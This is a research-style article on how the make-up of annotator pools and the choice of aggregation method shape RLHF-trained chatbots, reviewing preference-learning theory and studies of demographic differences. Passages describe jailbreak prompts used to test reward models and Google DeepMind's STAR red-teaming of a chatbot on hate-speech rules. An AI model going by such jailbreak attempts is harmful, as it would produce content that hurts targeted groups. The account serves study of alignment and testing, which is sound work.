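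They mainly propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model gives answers in proportion to the annotators' predicted preferences. The plain version often wrote gibberish, including one reply that repeated the word "thank" to the end. A modified version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% to 41%, but its writing was somewhat less fluent. In the two-group example, a perfect version would stop the amplification, but it would still give A either 58% or 40% of the time, depending on whom the company had asked.

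### One score for people who disagree

When there are more than two answers, each answer's score depends on which others are in the set. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another from the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

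The Borda count tends to favour answers that few people object to. It also makes the result depend on which answers the developer includes, so that choice can overturn a majority even when the annotators stay the same. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and the developer adds C, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C, so B gets the top score. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many such near-duplicates.

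Siththaranjan and colleagues focus on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. In their example, most customers of a chatbot for college applicants have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20%, low-income students, gain ten. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 1.2 points, yet 80% of the feedback is against it. If the low-income students gained only one point, the average would be a loss of 0.6, but the feedback would be the same. No method can distinguish these cases using only the comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.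 They also prove that training ranks answers by average benefit when differences between people act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. That is plausible for small differences in taste, but not for a grant that only some students can receive.

Strong preferences shouldn't necessarily count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators who understand the Borda count may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by marking the main rival to their favourite answer below answers they know are worse.

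Hidden context can come from the instructions annotators are given as well as from the annotators themselves. In one of Anthropic's public datasets, annotators judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each part and tested both on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and the harmlessness model 4% of the time. A model trained on both parts did so 25% of the time. The two parts also contained different conversations, but the size of the gap suggests that what a company asks annotators to judge can matter as much as whom it hires. When the researchers trained a model on both parts to predict a range of scores for each answer and used the low end of the range, the rate fell from 25% to 13%.

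Many developers also take a majority vote before training, which hides disagreement sooner. If three random annotators judge each pair and 58% of the pool prefers A, the majority favours A 62% of the time. At β = 0.1, the model then gives A 99% of the time instead of 96%. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

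### Methods that protect smaller groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF with a single reward model must fall short of the best model for a minority group by at least an amount that grows as the group's share of the feedback shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. The proof assumes that a score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer and that the group stands out clearly from the others.

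In one test, GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was twice as large as the second, accuracy fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, accuracy was 42%, worse than chance. Most of the drop therefore occurred between the equal split and the two-to-one split.

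Their alternative sorts annotators into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. On one pair of groups, the resulting model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's standards and 60% judged by the second's. A model trained with ordinary RLHF, on data with ten times as many examples from one group as from the other, won 55% and 45%. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, only 40 per group, and also judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when groups are neatly separated, though real annotators may not divide so cleanly.

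The method also has to compare one group's scores with another's, but annotators' choices show only how far apart the scores are within each group. In the two-group example, the method gives B almost every time if B's score is set to zero for both groups, but gives A and B equally often if each group's scores are centred on zero. The annotators' choices fit both versions equally well, so the developer has to decide how to compare the groups.

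In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average benefit an alignment method can lose in the worst case. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Let s measure how reliably a user picks the answer they value more. At s = 5, a user picks an answer they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. At this value of s, if each user makes only one comparison, there are populations in which any method gets at most about 40% of the best possible average benefit. For large s, this maximum share is about 2/s.

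Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a model whose answers would not lose, on average, to those of any other model. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for large s, RLHF can lose about twice as much even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and far more with one. Their results also cover direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical chatbot loses.

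But Nash learning doesn't protect minorities. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without a penalty, an answer that a majority prefers to each rival gets all of the probability. In the two-group example, the model would always give A when 58% of annotators prefer it, and never when 40% do.

One solution is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that matches the limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the best single coffee for the worst-served group would have given it 8% more benefit than the method did, and 28% more than Nash learning did. The developer has to name the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to, both during and after training. Using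 group membership this way may be acceptable for coffee, but many people would object to a chatbot that answers political questions according to their ethnicity.

### When reweighting works

A simpler remedy is to keep the standard method but give some annotators' choices more weight than others'. If the population is half group 1 and half group 2 but the annotator pool is 80% group 1, the developer can multiply group 1's choices by 0.625 and group 2's by 2.5. The share preferring A then falls from 58% to 40%, as it would if the pool were evenly split.

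This fails if the pool contains nobody from group 2, because there are then no choices from that group to multiply. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues has the same limit, since it can only find groups among the people who annotated the data.

A few members may not be enough either, because one person's choice can then decide the model's behaviour. Suppose only two of 100 annotators belong to group 2, and each judges this question once. Their choices now count 25 times each. If both prefer B, the weighted share for A is 35%, and at β = 0.1 the model gives A 0.2% of the time. If one of them prefers A, which has an 18% chance, the weighted share is 60% and the model gives A 98% of the time. A real reward model would reduce this effect by learning from similar questions, but in the guarantees of Brodkey and colleagues, accuracy for a group still depends on how many of its members take part.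 Under random sampling, a group that makes up 1% of users therefore needs a total sample 50 times as large as a group that makes up half, for the same accuracy.

Reweighting also assumes that the annotators from a group resemble its other members. When choosing annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI preferred candidates who agreed with its researchers on sensitive text. Giving the Filipino annotators more weight would have favoured Filipinos who passed that test, which isn't the same as representing Filipino opinion. Reweighting also requires the developer to record each annotator's relevant traits. Anthropic surveyed its 2022 red-teamers anonymously, so it could not have weighted them by background.

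Some annotators' choices may be unreliable whatever their background. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to people who contradict themselves and to questions that get different answers when reworded. It warns that strict filtering can discard valid judgments. If one group finds the instructions harder to follow, perhaps because they are in its second language, strict filtering could make the pool less representative of the public.

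### Why a representative pool can still overrule a minority

Suppose group 2 makes up 5% of both the public and the annotators. The share preferring A is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67, and at β = 0.1 the model gives A 99.9% of the time. Excluding group 2 would raise the share to 0.70 and barely change how often the model gives A, so including the minority in proportion to its size makes no practical difference to the answer.

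This is fair enough if the question is which of two jokes is funnier, but it is a serious problem if the joke is about group 2. The developer could ask only the people most affected, as *STAR* did when it matched annotators to the group under discussion, or choose an aggregation method that better protects small groups. Both options require the developer to judge whose opinion should count on which question, which can't be determined from the comparisons themselves.

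### When written rules outweigh annotators

Annotators' scores are often only part of the training signal. Suppose an AI grader also checks answers against the model specification and takes one point off A's score. With the 80% pool, A's lead of 0.32 becomes a deficit of 0.68, and at β = 0.1 the model gives A about 0.1% of the time. With equal groups it gives A even less often. The make-up of the pool decided the answer before, but now it hardly matters. Companies don't publish how often other training signals outweigh annotators' scores like this.

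Using a grader still leaves the problem of combining different people's views. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself made by combining views, and that someone still has to use judgement when its principles conflict. If the rules have more influence than the annotators, the views of the people who wrote the rules matter most.

Whether an unrepresentative pool of annotators is a fault depends on what annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model, in which annotators make the judgments the designers would have made. On that view, an unrepresentative pool is no problem, and a company would want annotators who think like its staff. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT fits this model well. On the "authority" model, annotators' judgments matter because of whom they represent, so leaving a group out is unfair in itself.

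A company that holds the extension view may reasonably prefer written rules, because they state its intentions more directly than thousands of comparisons do. But a rule adopted by six votes to five trains the model just as strongly as a unanimous one, whereas preference data records how many annotators disagreed, if the company keeps that information.

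## Experiments with annotators from different groups

The arithmetic in the last section assumed, for illustration, that the two groups had very different tastes. If real groups differ much less, it matters less whom a company hires. Researchers have tested how much the choice of annotators matters by asking people from different groups to rate the same answers, and by training models on each group's ratings and comparing the results.

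### Early datasets that recorded who the annotators were

Most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings of each item, too few to tell differences between groups from differences between individuals. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) therefore had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, made by combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They excluded 19 people who had rushed or given every conversation the same label, which left 104.

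Latine annotators agreed with each other most by a standard measure of reliability, but White annotators agreed most when measured by the share of people who chose the most popular response.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured annotators' beliefs as well as their identity. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts and then answered questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Black participants found these slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

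Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their gender did. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which corresponds to about 33% of the variation between people, compared with about 3% for gender. Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because the scale measures whether people deny racial inequality and some of the posts deny it too. But Sap and colleagues found the same link in a second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts. They also found that for anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs better than those of other people.

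A company that balances its annotators by race and gender could therefore still have a pool with lopsided beliefs. Balancing beliefs is also hard. Sap and colleagues screened recruits for political diversity but still ended up with 59% liberals and 29% conservatives.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) applied a similar approach to conversations with language models. Researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. A company's instructions would probably hide some of the differences between people that this design records.

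Groups don't differ on every kind of judgment. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 annotators read short scenarios and chose the better of two actions. Annotators of different nationalities, ages and genders picked actions that showed a particular trait at about the same rate. But in *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) showed people several models' answers to a dilemma and found that preferences differed significantly between demographic groups. Features of the wording, such as tentative phrasing, helped predict those differences.

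### How 1,095 people rated answers about gender

Ali and colleagues offer the most direct evidence because they both compared groups' ratings and trained models on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read a model's answers to five prompts and rated every answer for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

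Participants had plenty to disagree about, because every prompt was about gender and the answers came from a small model without safety filtering. For some answers, the researchers also told the model to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality.

Participants gave the same answer different ratings in 85.3% of cases. This is limited evidence of strong disagreement, because each answer had only about three annotators and "agree" versus "strongly agree" counted as a disagreement. Three people choosing at random among five options would differ 96% of the time.

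Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, not in the rating itself. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man who is similar in other respects has a 45% chance.

Ali and colleagues estimated 70 differences of this kind, and the table shows the seven that were statistically significant. The last column gives the share of the first group that would agree with a description if half of the comparison group did.

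| Groups compared | Description of the answer | Odds ratio | Share of the first group agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxic | 0.821 | 45% |
| Men with women | Stereotyped | 0.791 | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitive | 1.279 | 56% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.271 | 56% |
| Black with White participants | Sensitive | 1.582 | 61% |
| Black with White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.436 | 59% |
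| Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.594 | 37% |

In the paper's detailed results, conservatives rated the answers 27.1% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. The abstract mistakenly gives 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity. The error makes no practical difference, but people who quote the abstract will repeat it.

Chance alone would produce three or four significant results among 70 tests. But five of the seven significant results would each arise by chance at most about once in 500 tests, so most of the seven are probably real.

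Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five judgments. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on toxicity, and neither did Black and White participants.

For smaller groups, the lack of a significant result means little. The 23 participants of Middle Eastern or North African background had the same odds ratio for emotional awareness (1.436) as the 138 Black participants, but in such a small group it could easily have been due to chance.

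### Models trained on opposite groups

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The groups being compared each supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 5.0 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than models trained on Black participants' ratings.

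These gaps did not carry over to the other trait. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness, and the liberal, conservative, White and Black models did not differ detectably in toxicity. The general effect of training did carry over, however. Models trained on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings also became less toxic, by about 60% as much as models trained on toxicity ratings.

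Oddly, Black and conservative participants had rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings came out as less so. More lenient ratings should not explain this, because the training method learns only from which of two answers got the higher rating. A group that simply rated everything a little higher should train the same model.

The groups may have ranked the answers differently. GPT-4o-mini may also score emotional awareness more as White and liberal participants would, and that alone would give higher scores to models trained on those participants' ratings. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but a check by two people can't show whether Black or conservative annotators would have agreed too.

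### Groups compared with design choices

The same experiments can be used to compare the effect of who rates the data with the effect of how researchers use the ratings. Each row of this table shows the difference between two sets of trained models on the 100-point toxicity scale.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 3.4 points |
| Five-point scale or yes/no | 4.4 points |
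| Every rating or majority vote | 8.4 points |
| Direct preference optimisation or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 13.9 points |

Switching from male to female annotators therefore mattered about as much as switching from a yes/no question to a five-point scale, and much less than the choice of training method. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models, which is 53% more than the 15.8 points from majority voting, as mentioned in the last section.

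Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between annotators carries useful information. That may be true, but their other results suggest that much of the advantage of keeping all the ratings arose because majority voting works poorly with few annotators. Averaging the ratings also erases the disagreement, but it did nearly as well as keeping them all, with a cut of 22.9 points. Majority voting did hardly better than using a single annotator's rating (14.6 points). With about three annotators and five options, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting would probably do better with 20 annotators per answer.

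Training only on answers that everyone rated identically worked worst, with a cut of 3.9 points. It also left very little data, since annotators disagreed on 85% of the answers.

### What the training experiment leaves unsettled

Seven models is a good number for an experiment like this, but all seven were weak. Two scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the best scored 57%. Commercial chatbots are far more capable and go through much more post-training, which could either obscure a group's preferences or help the model learn them more precisely.

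The experiment's second limit is that its prompts were about gender. Men and women may well disagree more about those answers than about answers on tax or cooking, so the experiment probably overstates how much an annotator pool's sex ratio matters across everything people ask a chatbot. It also can't show how much ethnicity matters for prompts about ethnicity, where the gap between ethnic groups could be larger.

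Ali and colleagues also chose which groups to compare after seeing the ratings. They trained models on women's and men's toxicity ratings because those differed, and on political and ethnic groups' emotional awareness ratings for the same reason. This is a sensible way to test whether a known difference carries over to models trained on those ratings. But the gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 points come from comparisons that were likely to show a gap, so a typical pair of groups would probably show a smaller one.

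Finally, no company chooses between an all-women pool and an all-men pool. The shares of women in the 2022 surveys of OpenAI's annotators and Anthropic's red-teamers differed by only eight percentage points. If toxicity changed in proportion to the share of women, a difference of that size would change it by about 0.3 points. The amplification described in the last section could make the change larger, but the experiment included no mixed pools, so it provides no evidence on this.

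### Neutral preferences and national opinions

A group's influence on a model would be harder to notice if it came from their judgments of harmless material. For example, if Chilean annotators compared only answers about holidays and recipes, a model trained on their choices might still pick up Chilean views on religion or climate policy.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that a model trained on number sequences from another model could pick up that model's preference for owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. This gives some reason to think that people's ratings could also transmit unrelated preferences, but it is not obvious that they can.

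A small exploratory experiment at Stanford used conversations from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The researchers selected about 600 pairs of answers for each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico) and left out conversations about values or controversial subjects. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on each country's preferences. Then they compared the four copies' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

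The researchers found no reliable sign that opinions had carried over to the models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four models scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the other countries, by about 0.02, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. These differences would be expected even if the training had changed nothing, because a model that was already closer to American and British opinion would match its own country better if the researchers labelled it American and worse if they labelled it Chilean.

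The training did affect the models' style slightly. The American model used more colons, and the British one used more question marks. A simple classifier distinguished their writing with 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experiment used 600 pairs and a very small model, so it could have detected only a fairly strong effect. Still, its result agrees with that of Ali and colleagues, who found no spillover between traits, and neither result supports the concern that annotators' opinions affect a model through unrelated ratings.

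### Predicting a person's ratings from a profile

The results so far compare averages, which can hide much disagreement within each group. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity ratings, Ali and colleagues report an alpha of 0.38 among women and also among men, so raters of the same gender often disagreed about the same answer. Across the six groups, alpha ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants.

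Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how much a person's profile reveals about their ratings. They combined five US datasets, one of them from Aroyo and colleagues. In total, 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict how a given person would rate a given text.

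The researchers trained the model with four kinds of input:

- the text alone
- the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text with an ID number for the annotator
- the text with both the profile and the ID number

They first tested the models on new texts rated by annotators whose other ratings were in the training data. Profiles improved the predictions a little, and ID numbers improved them a lot more. Giving the model both worked no better than the ID number alone. When the model can link annotators to their ratings of other texts, their age, gender, race and education seem to add nothing.

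The second test used annotators who were new to the model, so ID numbers couldn't help. Profiles should have helped if people who share a profile rate texts alike, but adding them made almost no difference on any of the five tasks.

To find out why profiles had helped in the first test, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with annotators who shared a common combination. The large gains came from the unique ones, and the others showed no consistent improvement. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her, and the model learns her individual habits rather than those of Hispanic women in general.

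Developers can ask a language model to answer as if it belonged to a missing group, which is cheaper than recruiting more people but can be inaccurate. Orlikowski and colleagues found that Llama 3 predicted individual ratings poorly when they described the annotator to the model without training it. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help. As its subtitle indicates, *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) deals with cases where more attributes make a model agree less with people.

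The case against profiles has limits. All the annotators were in the United States, so the experiment can't show whether nationality predicts ratings. The profiles contained four traits but no beliefs, which were the strongest predictors in the work of Sap and colleagues. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found in 2023 that profiles worked better than ID numbers. A pattern that a model fails to find may still exist but be too weak to learn from a few hundred annotators.

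### When demographic information helps

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, suspected that the design of the model was partly to blame. They built one with several specialised components that uses two or three of them for each rating, depending on the text and the annotator's traits. On the largest of their five datasets, in which more than 17,000 people rated comments for toxicity, it predicted ratings better for every demographic group than every rival method, including that of Orlikowski and colleagues.

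However, the new model did worse than that approach on the chatbot conversations from Aroyo and colleagues. Demographics have little influence on the ratings in that dataset, so a model designed around them had little useful information to learn from.

The result is only a partial reply, because Xu and colleagues' model also learned each annotator's habits, and many annotators appeared in both the training and test data, from 40% in the toxicity dataset to 92% in the offensiveness dataset. It therefore shows that profiles can be useful alongside a record of someone's past ratings, but not that they help a model predict the ratings of annotators it hasn't seen before.

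Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tested predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. They split a hate-speech dataset of 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators into training and test data in 1,400 different ways, and each time measured how much demographic profiles improved the predictions. Profiles helped more when annotators had mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. They also helped more when there was more training data, and when that data included people with the same combination of traits as the test annotators.

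This makes sense because when nearly everyone agrees that a comment is hateful, the text alone is enough, and a profile can only add noise. A profile can help with a borderline comment, but only if the model has learned from fairly clear examples how the groups differ.

Adding annotators' profiles improved predictions only slightly, even in favourable conditions. Cai and Zafarani measured how often a model gives a comment labelled hateful a higher score than one labelled harmless. In one favourable case, adding profiles raised this from 64.7% to 66.0%. When they shuffled the profiles so that each annotator had somebody else's, it fell to 64.5%, which suggests that the improvement came from a real link between traits and ratings. In two less favourable cases, profiles made no difference. The researchers recommend using profiles only to adjust predictions that a model is unsure about when it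 has only the text.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They treat each rating as a sum of three parts:

rating = general view of the text + the group's typical deviation + the person's own deviation

A profile can help a model estimate the first two parts but not the third. Suppose the model predicts the average rating of n people, and σ² is the variance of their personal deviations. If those deviations are independent of one another, the expected squared error is:

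error = error in the first two parts + σ²/n

For a single person, n is 1, and the second term can be large enough to hide an improvement in the first. Averaging over 100 people makes the second term a hundred times smaller.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with three datasets fit this account. When models without special training reasoned about how an annotator's background might matter, their accuracy on individual ratings rose only from 58.7% to 58.8%. In models trained for the task, accuracy fell slightly. But when the team averaged the predictions for all of a text's annotators, the squared error was about a third lower than without profiles, in both kinds of model.

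Not all of this improvement came from knowledge about groups. Without profiles, the models predicted that annotators would agree almost unanimously that a text was harmless for 37% of texts, but annotators did so for only 17%. With profiles and reasoning, the models predicted this for 26% of texts. Merely mentioning that the annotator was a particular kind of person seems to have made the models more likely to predict disagreement.

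The same researchers also measured how much demographic traits explain annotators' disagreement about a text. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement in any of the three datasets, and the maximum was 1.7% in the conversations from Aroyo and colleagues. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%.

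### Group averages and individual people

Ali and colleagues provide good evidence that average ratings differ between groups, at least for some groups and some judgments. The evidence that a person's group predicts how they will rate an answer is weak. These findings are compatible, because group averages can differ even if group membership is a poor predictor of individual ratings.

The gap between men and women in Ali and colleagues' data shows how groups can differ on average even when knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their opinion. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men call an answer toxic. In a pool with equal numbers of each, someone who always guesses that an annotator said "not toxic" will be right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the annotator's gender doesn't improve on this, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for a man and either guess is equally likely to be right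 for a woman. Yet with thousands of annotators, the difference between the averages would be unmistakable.

The first claim matters more for a model that gives everyone the same answers, because training combines many choices, so personal quirks tend to cancel out while a difference shared by a whole group remains. The second claim matters for anyone who wants to simulate annotators, tailor answers to a user's demographic profile or treat one person's ratings as representative of a community.

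A company that adds one Black annotator to its pool mostly learns what that annotator thinks. It would need about 1,600 people from each group, each judging one answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between men and women. In a pool of about 40, like OpenAI's for InstructGPT, annotators' individual views don't average out, and they may have shaped the model more than the pool's demographic make-up did.

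## Experiments with engineers and red-teamers

The backgrounds of engineers and red-teamers could matter in different ways than annotators' backgrounds do. An engineer might write code that treats some people worse than others, and a red-teamer might never ask the question that would reveal the problem. One large experiment tested the first possibility, and another tested part of the second.

### Biased engineers or biased data

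In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application. The algorithms then scored 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions. The data came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could compare each prediction with the person's real test result. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

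About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task counted as graded homework. The rest were freelancers. Across both groups, 71% were men; 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

- biased training data
- training data without the bias
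- biased data, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- biased data, with the reminder and a short, plainly written guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample

The preregistration for *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) describes the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. Companies often have to use such data because it is what they already have. Within each condition, the researchers also randomly varied the rewards for accurate predictions.

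Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer on their algorithms and responded more to rewards when they had good data, presumably because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is sound. The effect of data therefore depends partly on people, though more on their effort and incentives than on who they are.

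The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it and ended up with worse algorithms than engineers who received only the reminder.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code. The same was true of engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. The researchers had registered their plan to compare men with other programmers before seeing the results. The finding is firmer for women, who numbered over 100, than for Black and Latino engineers, who numbered only about 20, or five in each condition. With so few Black and Latino engineers, the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

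The experiment also did not test whether engineers' backgrounds affect which data they collect or consider good enough, because the researchers chose the data and the task. In a company, somebody has to make those decisions. A woman might be no better than a man at correcting a sample that under-represents capable women, but she might be more likely to object to using it. The engineers were also mostly at the start of their careers. The researchers had planned to recruit 200 professional developers, but only 60 freelancers took part.

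### Equal bias, different errors

Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, and that this was particularly true of men. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave more accurate results than averaging two men's, because the man's and woman's errors partly cancelled out, while the errors two men shared remained.

This is consistent with the finding that women's code was no less biased, because bias and error are different. Suppose two men and a woman each write an algorithm that scores four female applicants. The table uses made-up numbers to show how many points too high or too low each prediction is.

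| Applicant | First man | Second man | Female engineer | Average of the two men | Average of a man and the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −10 | −10 | +2 | −10 | −4 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | −10 | +2 | −4 |
| 4 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Mean error (bias) | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Mean squared error | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 34 |

The three engineers' algorithms are equally inaccurate, and each underrates the applicants by four points on average. But the woman's algorithm makes its errors on different applicants from the men's, so averaging her predictions with one man's cuts the squared error from 52 to 34. The averaged predictions are still four points too low on average, because both algorithms have that same bias.

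In general, let b be the bias that all engineers share, σ² the variance of their errors around it, and ρ the correlation between two engineers' errors. Averaging the predictions of n engineers gives:

mean squared error = b² + σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

In the table, b² is 16 and σ² is 36. The two men's errors have a correlation of 1, which is unrealistically high. If it were 0.5, averaging two men would give an error of 43, and adding more men would bring it down towards 34 but never below. Averaging just one man and one woman whose errors are uncorrelated gives an error of 34.

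Cowgill and colleagues combined algorithms that engineers had written separately, so the experiment didn't test mixed teams working together. A real team normally discusses the problem and builds one system, and a persuasive colleague could then spread an error that averaging would have diluted. The public version of the registered plan also doesn't mention correlated errors, so the finding about them deserves a little more caution than the comparison of bias. Researchers can't randomly assign an engineer's gender, so the women may have made different errors because of their training or previous jobs.

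The web address of VentureBeat's article on the study still contains the words "white men are the worst at reducing ai bias", although a notice at the top now says the outlet misinterpreted the findings and has corrected its headline and text. The corrected article accurately reports that individual engineers were about equally biased, but concludes that more diverse teams will reduce "compounding biases". Cowgill and colleagues support a narrower claim, that averaging across genders makes predictions more accurate. As the table shows, a mixed pair can be more accurate and still underrate women just as much.

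### Engineers' beliefs about responsibility

Beliefs may divide engineers more than gender does, as they did with annotators. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons (2024) randomly gave 263 programmers in the United States one of two texts. One said that experts consider programmers partly responsible for preventing bias in AI, and the other said that experts consider it someone else's job. The programmers then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they intended to correct bias.

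The half of participants who most favoured equality between social groups scored about 5.6 or 5.7 whichever text they read. The other half averaged 3.71 after reading the text that denied responsibility and 5.02 after the text that affirmed it. The affirming text therefore closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two halves. Women favoured equality more than men did. The effect of the message did not differ significantly by gender, though only 59 women took part.

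This experiment measured intentions a few minutes after telling people what experts supposedly thought. Some participants may have given the answer the text seemed to call for. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, where engineers had to write working code, a reminder about bias did little to reduce it. A company that wants less biased systems will probably gain more from better data than from a message about responsibility.

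### Insiders and outsiders as judges

Google DeepMind's *STAR* compared people inside and outside a targeted group, both as attackers and as judges of the results. In January 2024, its 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a company's chatbot. A program assembled instructions at random for each conversation, covering which rule the red-teamer should try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, and what kind of user to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group by race, gender or both. Red-teamers chose the topic themselves.

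Two annotators then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule and explained their reasoning. If they disagreed strongly, a third person read both explanations and gave another verdict. Annotators normally belonged to the group the red-teamer had targeted, but the researchers also collected judgments from outsiders for comparison.

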